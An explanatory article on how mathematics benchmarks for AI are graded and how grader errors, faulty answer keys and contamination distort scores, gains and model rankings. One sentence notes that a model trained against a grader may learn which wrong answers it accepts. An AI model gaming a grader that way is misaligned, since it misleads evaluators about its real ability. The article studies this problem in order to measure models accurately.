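# How mathematics benchmarks for AI are graded, and what grading errors do to measured progress

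## What a mathematics benchmark score counts

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to AI models to measure how well they do mathematics. Most problems have a stored answer, and these answers form the answer key. A grader, which may be a computer program, a language model, a person or a proof-checking system, decides whether each of a model's answers counts as correct. The score is the percentage of answers that the grader accepts. Developers quote these scores when they release new models, and a rise from one model to the next is the usual evidence that AI has improved at mathematics.

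Two benchmarks from 2021 set the pattern for later ones. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,000 of them reserved for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of arithmetic and has a single number as its answer. In one, six people at a party drink from three 12-packs of soda, some taking three cans and others four or five, and the model must work out how many cans remain. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The language models tested in that paper solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of them. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend in accuracy with model size and estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable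 numbers inside it) to reach 40%, which they called impractical.

Models got there much sooner, and not through size alone. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, note that a Google model passed 90% on GSM8K after roughly three years and that OpenAI's o1 came close to a perfect score on MATH in December 2024. Both benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that the strongest models score too close to the top to be told apart. For this reason, Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard based on 500 of the MATH problems, no longer accepts new models. Its final ranking, from January 2026, has the top three at 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%, or 482, 481 and 480 accepted answers out of 500, so a single marking error is enough to turn first place into a tie. Some developers have stopped reporting a MATH-500 score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked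 Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models without one.

### From a solution to a score

Vals AI reproduces one MATH problem and a model's attempt at it. The problem asks for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The prompt instructs the model to put its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The model rewrites the sum as 3 + cot²20° + cot²40° + cot²80°, gives 8 as the sum of the three squared cotangents, and puts 11 in the box. The grader extracts the 11 and compares it with the answer key, ignoring the rest of the response. The true value is 12, so the grader marks the answer incorrect. Had the model put 12 in the box, its score would have been 0.2 percentage points higher.

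*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on competitions that have just taken place. A program converts the model's boxed text into an algebraic expression, and sympy, a software library for symbolic algebra, tests whether that expression equals the one in the key. A language model also checks the answer, and a person reviews every case where the two checks disagree. Because a model's output varies between runs, each model attempts each problem four times and the score is the average.

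The research group Epoch AI runs *MATH Level 5* on the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH's test set. The last line of a response must be "ANSWER:" followed by the answer, which doesn't go in a box. A response without that line earns no points, even if its mathematics is correct. Epoch AI applies three graders to the same answers. The first compares strings of characters after standardising notation. The second uses sympy, so it recognises that 5/2 and 2.5 are equal. The third is a language model, whose scores appear in most of Epoch AI's charts. The graders can disagree, so one set of answers can have three different scores.

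### Three kinds of task

GSM8K and MATH set final-answer tasks, in which the model may reason at any length but only the number or expression at the end is graded. Two kinds of grader can do this cheaply and in bulk. A rule-based checker extracts the answer and compares it with the key using fixed rules or symbolic algebra, while a model judge is a language model that decides whether the answer and the key are equivalent. Neither needs to follow the reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues observed that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed steps.

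Some tasks require a written proof instead of a number, as International Mathematical Olympiad problems do. Someone has to read each proof to grade it. Competitions seldom publish their marking schemes, so Balunovic and colleagues had experts write one that states how many points each part of a proof earns. Two judges then scored each anonymised proof independently and wrote down their reasons. At the 2025 Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for students. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends this as a model for evaluating other kinds of work. The mathematicians who wrote First Proof's research-level questions also graded the answers, according to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026). All this grading takes scarce expert time. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025)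 presents an automatic proof grader whose scores correlate strongly with human ones, but still leaves definitive assessments to human experts.

In a formal-proof task, the model writes its proof in a language that a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check step by step. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. All were unsolved in August 2026, so the benchmark has no answer key. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A program called Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture, that it relies only on permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel, the core that verifies each inference, accepts it. By the end of October 2026, AI systems and mathematicians had settled 17 of the 68 between them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a section of the same type that MathArena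 has added, in which models receive each problem both in words and in Lean.

### Correct answers and accepted answers

Whatever the task, two quantities need separate names. True accuracy is the share of problems that the model solves correctly in fact. The reported score is the share of its answers that the grader accepts. They coincide only if the grader makes no errors or if its errors happen to cancel. Suppose that a model gives 100 answers, and that somebody later establishes beyond doubt which of them were right:

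| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Answer is wrong | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

In this example, a model answers 70 of 100 problems correctly, but its reported score is 69%. The grader rejected 7 of the 70 correct answers, a false rejection rate of 10%, and accepted 6 of the 30 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 20%. The first rate is a share of the correct answers and the second a share of the wrong ones, so neither can be calculated from the reported score alone. The grader misjudged 13 answers, but the score is only one point too low because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that the individual answers were graded correctly.

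In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) define the two rates in the same way and call them "false positive" and "false negative". They add that calling an answer "correct" already involves a decision about what the benchmark should reward. If it is supposed to reward valid reasoning, a right answer from faulty steps belongs in the row for wrong answers. Final-answer benchmarks ordinarily require only the right answer.

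### Where the errors enter

A final-answer score can be wrong because of an error in the problem, the answer key, the extraction of the model's answer, or the comparison of that answer with the key. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports examples from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. One problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" but contains no figure. GPT-5 replied that it needed the diagram, and the grader, whose key gave 23 as the answer, marked the reply incorrect.

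Another problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many. For example, 9 and 2 work because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave all the solutions, but a model judge that had been told to treat the key as correct rejected its answer.

Extraction fails when the answer is not where the grader looks for it. Epoch AI reports that one model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% on a multiple-choice science test where random guessing would average 25%. The model had not put its answers in the required format, and strict scoring gave those responses no credit. Comparison fails when the grader does not recognize a correct answer written in a different form. Ballon and colleagues describe a geometry problem whose answer key gives 1/2 + √93/6. GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number, but Omni-Judge, a language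 model trained to grade the benchmark that includes this problem, marked it wrong.

In all four of these cases, a model loses credit. Errors can also give a model credit it hasn't earned. Gupta and Joshi cite a checking program that accepts answers off by one whenever the stored answer is 10,000 or more, and a wrong entry in an answer key rewards any model that makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it. With proofs, human markers can overlook a gap, and Lean's kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone has mistranslated the problem into Lean, a valid proof may not solve the original problem.

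### Why mathematics suits the study of wrong answers

Even so, mathematics is one of the better subjects for studying how graders detect errors. The trigonometric sum equals 12 whatever a grader's taste or background. Two graders who disagree about it can settle the question by working out the sum, whereas there may be no fact that settles a disagreement about an essay. Much of the checking can also be automated, which is part of why Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranks mathematics among the clearest tests of AI reasoning.

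A wrong solution also contains a specific mistake, which a reader can often confirm without being able to solve the problem. The model that answered 11 had written its three squares as approximately 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. Anyone with a calculator can see that they add up to about 9, but the model put 8. Marro and colleagues call this kind of evidence a witness: something that proves an answer wrong and that a checker can verify from a short excerpt. A mathematician who could not vouch for a 50-page proof may still be able to say whether one disputed step follows from the step before. They acknowledge that failing to find a witness does not prove an answer right.

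Because an error occurs at a particular step, researchers can test whether a grader finds it. They can plant a mistake in a correct solution, or collect mistakes that models make unprompted and mark where each one begins. Planting is quicker, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) warns that it can produce errors that would not arise in practice. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators with doctoral-level training to find the earliest wrong step in solutions written by language models, with reference solutions to consult. They used up to five annotators per solution, kept it only if three agreed, and discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. Several experts together can therefore settle most cases, though the first three annotators had all agreed on fewer than half of the faulty olympiad-level solutions kept from Omni-MATH.

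Graders can disagree about answers to mathematics problems even when each answer is either right or wrong. When Ballon and colleagues had two language models grade the same set of answers by Gemini 3 Pro, its measured accuracy was 83.4% with one grader and 89.9% with the other.

### Contamination

Scores can also rise through contamination, which occurs when a model's training data included the benchmark's problems. Benchmark problems and old competition papers circulate on the internet with their solutions, and developers train models on text from the internet. A model may therefore recall an answer instead of working it out. A recalled answer is still correct, so accepting it is not a grading error, and re-marking would not change the score. However, the score is no longer reliable evidence of the model's ability to solve new problems.

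Balunovic and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored higher on the 2024 edition than expected from the human results, often by 10 to 20 points and in one case by about 40. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition.

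A more direct test shows a model the first part of a problem and asks it to continue the text. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) recounts the best-known result, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem and reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH-500, but for almost none of the problems that appeared after its training. In one setting of *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the same model solved 50.6% of MATH-500 problems from the full text and 20.2% from only the first 60%. The completion test can also give false positives, because the ending of a competition problem is sometimes easy to guess. Given 80% of the text, models exactly completed 6.2% of the problems from AIME 2026, which cannot have been in their training data. That rate is far too low to explain the 54.6%, but it makes a low positive rate hard to interpret.

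An evaluator can address grading error by correcting the key, improving the checker or re-marking a sample by hand. Avoiding contamination instead requires problems that the model cannot have seen, which is why MathArena waits for new competitions and why Epoch AI proposes to drop any Erdős conjecture resolved before a model's training ended. One item in Omni-MATH shows that a correctly graded answer can still suggest contamination. It asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at the November 2023 HMMT competition, which nobody could work out without the question papers. GPT-5 answered 22, which matched the key, and the grader accepted it. Ballon and colleagues took the answer as a hint that the competition had leaked into the training data, and they marked the problem for deletion.

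## How marking errors change a score and a gain

A model's true accuracy and the grader's two error rates together determine the reported score. Write *a* for the true accuracy, *f* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. A share *a* of the answers are correct, and the grader accepts 1 − *r* of them. The other 1 − *a* are wrong, and the grader accepts *f* of those. Adding the two gives the reported score *R*:

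*R* = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

or, with the terms in *a* collected,

*R* = *f* + (1 − *f* − *r*) × *a*

In the earlier example of 100 answers, *a* was 0.70, *f* was 0.20 and *r* was 0.10, so *R* is 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.69, which matches the 69 accepted answers. The reported score plotted against true accuracy is a straight line, from *f* for a model that solves nothing to 1 − *r* for a model that solves everything. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same line for language models that judge answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using the medical terms sensitivity (1 − *r*) and specificity (1 − *f*). Their derivation doesn't depend on the grader being a language model, so it also holds for a rule-based checker or a human marker. On a test of limited size, the actual score will vary around *R* by chance.

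### Higher scores and smaller gains

Suppose that a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. The line is then *R* = 0.20 + 0.75*a*:

| True accuracy | Reported score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.75% | +18.75 |
| 40% | 50% | +10 |
| 50% | 57.5% | +7.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 87.5% | −2.5 |
| 100% | 95% | −5 |

A model that solves 5% of the problems scores about 24%, and 19 of those points come from wrong answers marked correct. Weak models gain the most because they have the most wrong answers for the grader to accept. As accuracy rises, the grader has fewer wrong answers to accept and more correct ones to reject. The two kinds of error balance when *f* × (1 − *a*) equals *r* × *a*, or *a* = *f*/(*f* + *r*). Here that threshold is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. The grader inflates the scores of models whose true accuracy is below the threshold and deflates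 the scores of those above it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with *f* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, for which the threshold is 75%.

The accuracy above which a grader understates a model's performance can differ widely between graders. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. At those rates, the checker understates every model's accuracy, while the judge overstates accuracy below about 67% and understates it above that. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score about 45% with the checker and 59% with the judge. At 90%, the judge would give the lower score, about 79% compared with the checker's 81%.

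If the grader has the same error rates for two models, subtracting one score from the other removes the leading *f*, and the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *f* − *r*. In the table, a true rise from 40% to 50% appears as a rise from 50% to 57.5%. Both scores are too high, but the reported gain is 7.5 points instead of 10. A lenient grader therefore understates progress as long as its leniency stays constant.

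The scaling factor 1 − *f* − *r* is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. On the MATH-500 figures, it is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model judge, so a true 10-point gain would appear as about 9 points with the checker and 5 with the judge. If *f* and *r* add up to 1, the factor is zero and every model gets the same expected score. This happens when a grader tosses a coin or accepts every answer. If *f* and *r* add up to more than 1, better models get lower expected scores.

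Shrinking a gap also makes it harder to tell from chance. The scatter from testing on a limited set of problems doesn't shrink in proportion, so an evaluator needs roughly 1/J² times as many problems to see the same true gap equally clearly. That is about 1.8 times as many at J = 0.75 and four times at J = 0.5. Extra problems reduce the scatter but not the bias in the score. Lee and colleagues simulated tests of 1,000 responses with their example judge, 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values. An evaluator who knows *f* and *r* can solve the formula for *a*, but estimating them takes a sample of answers marked by people.

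### When the error rates differ between models

So far we have assumed that the grader's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose instead that two models each solve 40% of the problems, with *r* = 0.05 for both, but the grader accepts 20% of the older model's wrong answers and 30% of the newer model's. Out of 100 answers from each model, the grader accepts 38 of the 40 correct ones. It also accepts 12 of the older model's 60 wrong answers and 18 of the newer model's 60. The reported scores are therefore 50% and 56%, a six-point gain even though both models solved the same number of problems.

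A fall in *r* can have the same effect. If a model stays at 70% true accuracy while its false rejection rate drops from 10% to 2%, its score rises by 5.6 points. Learning to write answers in the format the grader expects could be enough to cause that drop. Training a model against a grader can also raise *f*, because the model may learn which wrong answers the grader accepts.

Differences in error rates can put two models in the wrong order. Let one model solve 60% of the problems and have *f* = 0.10, and let another solve 58% and have *f* = 0.20, again with *r* = 0.05 for both. The better model scores 61% and the worse one 63.5%. The general rule for going from an old model to a new one is:

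reported gain = (1 − *f* − *r*) × true gain + (1 − *a*) × change in *f* − *a* × change in *r*

The *f* and *r* in the scaling factor belong to the old model, and *a* is the new model's true accuracy. The true gain from 58% to 60% adds 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points to the reported score. The lower false acceptance rate subtracts 0.40 × 10 = 4 points, so the reported score falls by 2.5 points.

Under this rule, which error rate matters more depends on the model's accuracy. A one-point change in *f* moves the score by 0.8 points for a model at 20% accuracy, but by only 0.05 for a model at 95%. A one-point change in *r* moves those scores by 0.2 and 0.95 points. On a nearly saturated benchmark, then, grading errors affect the order of the top models mainly through rejected correct answers. On Vals AI's MATH 500 leaderboard, a difference of about a quarter of a point in *r* could reorder the top three.

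There is good evidence that *f* varies with the model under test, at least for judges that have no answer key. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without reference answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B had a false acceptance rate of 0.32 on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 0.83 on those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the increase was not due to a difference in the problems. Case studies suggested that it occurs because weak models contradict themselves, while strong models tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument.

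If two models each had 40% true accuracy and those two false acceptance rates, with *r* at 0.05, they would score about 57% and 88%. A judge with an answer key has an easier task and shouldn't be expected to fail this badly. But a judge that accepts wrong answers more often from stronger models can still make a small improvement look large, whereas constant errors make improvements look smaller.

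Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a true reversal on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Because the benchmark has a key, Fiedler could compare the judges' scores with the models' actual accuracy. These are the results for one of the judges, Mistral Large:

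| Subject | Gemma 3, true | Qwen 2.5, true | Gemma 3, reported | Qwen 2.5, reported | True gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 73.5% | 77.6% | 82.2% | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| Biology | 76.6% | 71.8% | 69.9% | 82.6% | +4.8 | −12.7 |

In mathematics the two models were practically tied, but the judge put Qwen clearly ahead. In biology Gemma was nearly five points better, but the judge scored it almost 13 points lower than Qwen. Most of that reversal came from false rejections. The judge rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct biology responses and about 1% of Qwen's, which lowered Gemma's score relative to Qwen's by about 18 points under the rule above. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put the models in the wrong order in both subjects.

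### Wrong answers in the key

Errors in the answer key can distort scores in the same ways, even when answers are compared perfectly. Suppose 4 of 100 stored answers are wrong. A model that solves every problem will score 96%, because it disagrees with the key on those four. A model can score higher only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key on at least one of them. A second model that solves 95 of the 96 correctly keyed problems and repeats the key's four errors will score 99%, three points above the perfect solver, although its true accuracy is 95%.

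Errors in the answer key lower a model's score if the model gives the correct answers to the affected problems more often than the key's answers, and raise it if the reverse is true. Models will rarely reproduce random slips in the key, such as a mistyped digit. But a model may give the key's wrong answer if it takes the same tempting but invalid shortcut as the person who wrote the key, or if the faulty key was in its training data.

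Ballon and colleagues examined 100 of GPT-5's answers on which two judges disagreed and found that the answer key was wrong or incomplete for 11 of them. Disputed answers are more likely than others to involve a faulty key, so the 11% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

The best-known study of how wrong answer keys affect comparisons between models predates current language models and deals mostly with images. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. Correcting or removing the wrong labels in two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, did not change the ranking of models. On the mislabelled images, however, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and matched the corrected labels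 less often. The larger models had learned the systematic errors in the labelling and received credit for them. On ImageNet, the small ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images had been about six percentage points higher.

### When rankings survive

People often defend imperfect benchmarks by arguing that the ranking of models can be trusted even if the scores are unreliable. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, supports this argument with historical evidence from image recognition. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on other image datasets, although their accuracies differed between datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to resemble ImageNet only in size, and the main models of the period ranked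 in the same order on it. The essay makes this case less confidently for language models, because only their developers know what they were trained on, and models used as judges favour their own output.

The defence is correct if all models attempt the same problems, *f* and *r* are the same for every model, and *f* + *r* is less than 1. A higher true accuracy then always means a higher expected score. The ranking can also be correct with unequal error rates if the gap in true accuracy is large enough. With *f* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.05 for the worse model, a better model at 60% that leads by two points keeps its lead unless its *f* is at least 3.75 points lower. If it leads by ten points, its *f* would have to be at least 18.75 points lower. Grading errors are therefore a serious objection to a ranking only when the models are close in true accuracy.

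A grader can have different error rates for different models even if it applies the same standard to each. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, judges without a key rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Suppose a grader with those rejection rates marks answers to 200 problems and never accepts a wrong one. One model solves all 50 of the easiest problems and nothing else. Another solves 40 of the easiest and 12 of the hardest. The second model solves more problems, 52 against 50, but the grader will accept about 46 of its answers and about 50 of the first model's. The models have different values of *r* because they solve different problems, and this would happen even if the grader didn't know which model it was marking.

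*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) works out when wrong keys preserve the expected order of two models, for questions with two possible answers. If the key is right with probability *q*, independently of which model is right, the expected measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 2*q* − 1. This is the same scaling factor as before, with *f* and *r* both equal to 1 − *q*. Problems that both models get right or both get wrong cannot affect the gap, so only the key's accuracy on the remaining problems matters. The better model is still expected to score higher as long as the key is at least as accurate on problems that only the better model gets right as on problems that only the worse model gets right.

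Errors in the answer key can reverse the order of two models. Suppose the better model alone solves 12 problems and the worse model alone solves 10. If the key is wrong only on 2 of the 12, and the worse model's answers match those errors, the better model gets 10 points from these problems and the worse model gets 12. Dorner and Hardt give the example of a worse model that learned the test set's errors by training on part of it.

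Using a model's answers as the key is riskier still. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that on two-answer questions such a key exactly reverses the order of models that are right wherever the key is right and also on some questions where it is wrong. If the key is right on 80 of 100 questions, and two models solve those 80 plus 5 and 10 more, their true scores are 85% and 90%. Only the 5 and 10 extra correct answers are marked wrong, so the reported scores are 95% and 90%. In mathematics, answers are usually open-ended, so two wrong answers need not match. If they never do, both models score 80% and the benchmark cannot separate them.

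A grader can agree closely with human experts and still distort scores, because the agreement rate doesn't show whether its errors are false acceptances or false rejections. Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader that is right about 95% of a model's answers can still put the model's score off by five points in either direction. A model with a true score of 60% could get 65% if all the errors are false acceptances, while one with a true score of 68% could get 63% if they are all false rejections. Without further information, 95% agreement guarantees the order of two models only if they are more than ten points apart. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99% for each. This is the worst case, and errors usually cancel to some extent, but Ballon and colleagues found that the order of five strong models changed depending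 on the judge.

A correct gap does not prove that the grading was sound, either. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Fiedler found true accuracies of 33.4% for Gemma 3 and 30.8% for Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, reported 72.3% and 69.8%. Both scores were about 39 points too high, yet the reported gap of 2.5 points was almost exactly right. If the judge's error rates had been the same for both models, the gap would have shrunk to half a point or less, because the scaling factor was below 0.2 for each. Differences in the error rates happened to make up the rest. Gemma 4 31B judged both models' law answers more accurately, but it reported a four-point lead for Qwen.

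## Checking the problems and the answer key

A grader can compare every answer with the key perfectly and still produce a wrong score, because the key may be wrong or the problem may be impossible to solve as written. Evaluators therefore read each problem to make sure that it is complete and has exactly one answer. Someone who hasn't seen the key then solves it. This takes a long time for hard problems, so evaluators often use language models to find suspicious ones, such as those where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Experts decide which answer is right, and evaluators correct or remove the faulty problems and score the models again.

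The main obstacle to checking a benchmark is the amount of expert work it takes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) gives the example of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, more than any single expert could check.

### Reading the problems

A fixed list of questions helps reviewers notice what is missing from a problem. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level problems, four doctoral students in mathematics rated problems on their notation, terminology, assumptions and clarity of goal. They also checked for references to text that the reader cannot see, and had to either describe a concern or state that they had found none. They gave 93.5% of the problems they reviewed the top rating for assumptions and well-posedness, but they picked problems from areas they knew, so the rate may be different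 for the rest of the collection.

Ballon and colleagues produced Omni-MATH-2, a cleaned version of Omni-MATH. They first ran all 4,428 problem statements through LaTeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics, and repaired the ones that failed. A mathematician then read the typeset problems twice to check whether each one contained a question, gave enough information to answer it, and could be marked by a grader given only the final answer. Some entries were part b or c of a longer problem and lacked the background given in part a. Where something was missing, the researchers looked for the original competition paper or asked GPT-5.1.

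The researchers edited 647 problems (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary final-answer grading. Of the tagged problems, 115 require a proof, 61 come with an image, 54 require an estimate and 25 should be deleted; a few belong to more than one group. On one estimation problem, GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the competition's rules, but the grader compared it with the exact value and marked it wrong. On 28 of the 61 image problems, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to answer, and the researchers confirmed that the information was missing.

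Reading a problem is not enough to establish that it has one answer. While studying 100 disputed answers by GPT-5, the same researchers found three more badly posed problems, besides the 11 faulty keys mentioned earlier. The ambiguities went unnoticed in two readings and became clear only when someone tried to solve the problems. Ballon and colleagues did not check the whole answer key, partly because some problems had no reliable answer to check it against. Omni-MATH-2 therefore has cleaner problem statements than Omni-MATH, but its key may still contain many errors.

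### FrontierMath's error rate, from 5% to 42%

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished problems that Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. The benchmark originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. A model submits a short Python program that returns its answer, and a script checks the result. A model can therefore lose a point because of an error in the problem statement, the stored answer or the script.

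When Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, announced the benchmark, they reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random subsample and offered bounties for errors. The second reviews found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, which the announcement compared to the error rate of ImageNet. Later estimates were very different:

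| Date | Basis | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second expert reviews of a random subsample | About 5% |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's recollection of its estimate at the original release | 7% |
| October 2025 | Known errors that Epoch AI had not yet corrected | 2% |
| May 2026 | Fatal errors flagged by an AI-assisted review | About 33% |
| June 2026 | Errors addressed in version 2 | 42% |

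The two figures for October 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), which used 10% as a cautious upper figure. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the AI-assisted review had flagged about a third of the problems. It thought most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had reviewed the flagged problems. It released version 2 on 12 June. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, it changed or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

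Chance in sampling can hardly explain why the early reviews found so few errors. If 42% of the problems had been faulty, a random sample of only 20 would have had about a 0.03% chance of containing at most one faulty problem. The benchmark grew after November 2024, so the first and last figures don't describe exactly the same problems, but the reviewers probably also missed errors. Following the author's solution is much quicker than spending a day finding one's own, but a reviewer who follows it can easily accept the author's mistake. By 2026, language models could attempt the problems from the statements alone, which made independent solutions much easier to obtain.

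### What the errors did to FrontierMath scores

The changelog allows a rough estimate of the highest score a model could have earned on version 1. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. If every fault caused the grader to reject a correct answer, a perfect solver would have got 31 of 50, or 62%. Published scores covered only the 48 private problems, where the ceiling would have been 60% to 65%, depending on whether the two public problems were faulty. In Tiers 1–3, where 128 of the 300 problems were faulty, the ceiling would have been 57%.

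These ceilings assume the worst case, in which a model gets no credit on any faulty problem. In practice, an error in a statement may leave the answer unchanged, and a model can give the same wrong answer as the key. In the worst case, a model that is equally good at sound and faulty problems would score 0.62 times its true accuracy on Tier 4. It would lose about 2 points at a true accuracy of 5% and 34 points at 90%. This helps explain why the errors attracted little attention at first. In November 2024, no model that Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of FrontierMath, so nearly all rejected answers would have been wrong anyway.

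Faults that lower every model's score by the same factor don't change the ranking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports roughly this pattern for version 2, with scores rising for all models and rankings staying similar. Claude Fable 5 led at the release, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026, solving 40 of the 41 remaining private problems. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

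Scores on version 1 were far lower. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro once held the Tier 4 record with 13%, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 19%. The rise from 19% to 88% overstates how much the models improved, because part of it came from better problems.

Faulty problems also affected a forecast. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, had been solved by some model in at least one run. It estimated that this share would stay below 70% however many times the same models tried. It then subtracted a cautious 10% for errors from the remainder and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. As a check, it had GPT-5 attempt ten randomly chosen unsolved problems 100 more times each, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

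A problem with a wrong key would also count as unsolved, even if the model solved it correctly. Models left 125 private problems unsolved, and Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 problems in Tiers 1–3. These may not be the same problems, since models can solve some faulty problems and fail many sound ones. But with an error rate of about 43% instead of 10%, the calculation no longer supports the conclusion that a fifth of the benchmark was too hard.

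### Looking for disputed keys

Strong models' answers can show where to look for errors. Several models gave 281718171540 as the answer to one of FrontierMath's public problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that this was the correct answer to the problem as printed, but that the problem statement contained a mistake. Two solvers are very unlikely to arrive at the same wrong 12-digit number by chance, but they might share a faulty shortcut, so their agreement is a reason to investigate and not a proof.

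In multiple-choice tests, agreement among models is weaker evidence because there are only a few possible answers, but it can still be reliable if enough models agree. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and it differed from the key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' shared answer was right in 61. In the other two, either no option was fully correct or the experts preferred a different one.

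One of the questions is what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer in the key was that both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to domestic spending as it subtracts from net exports.

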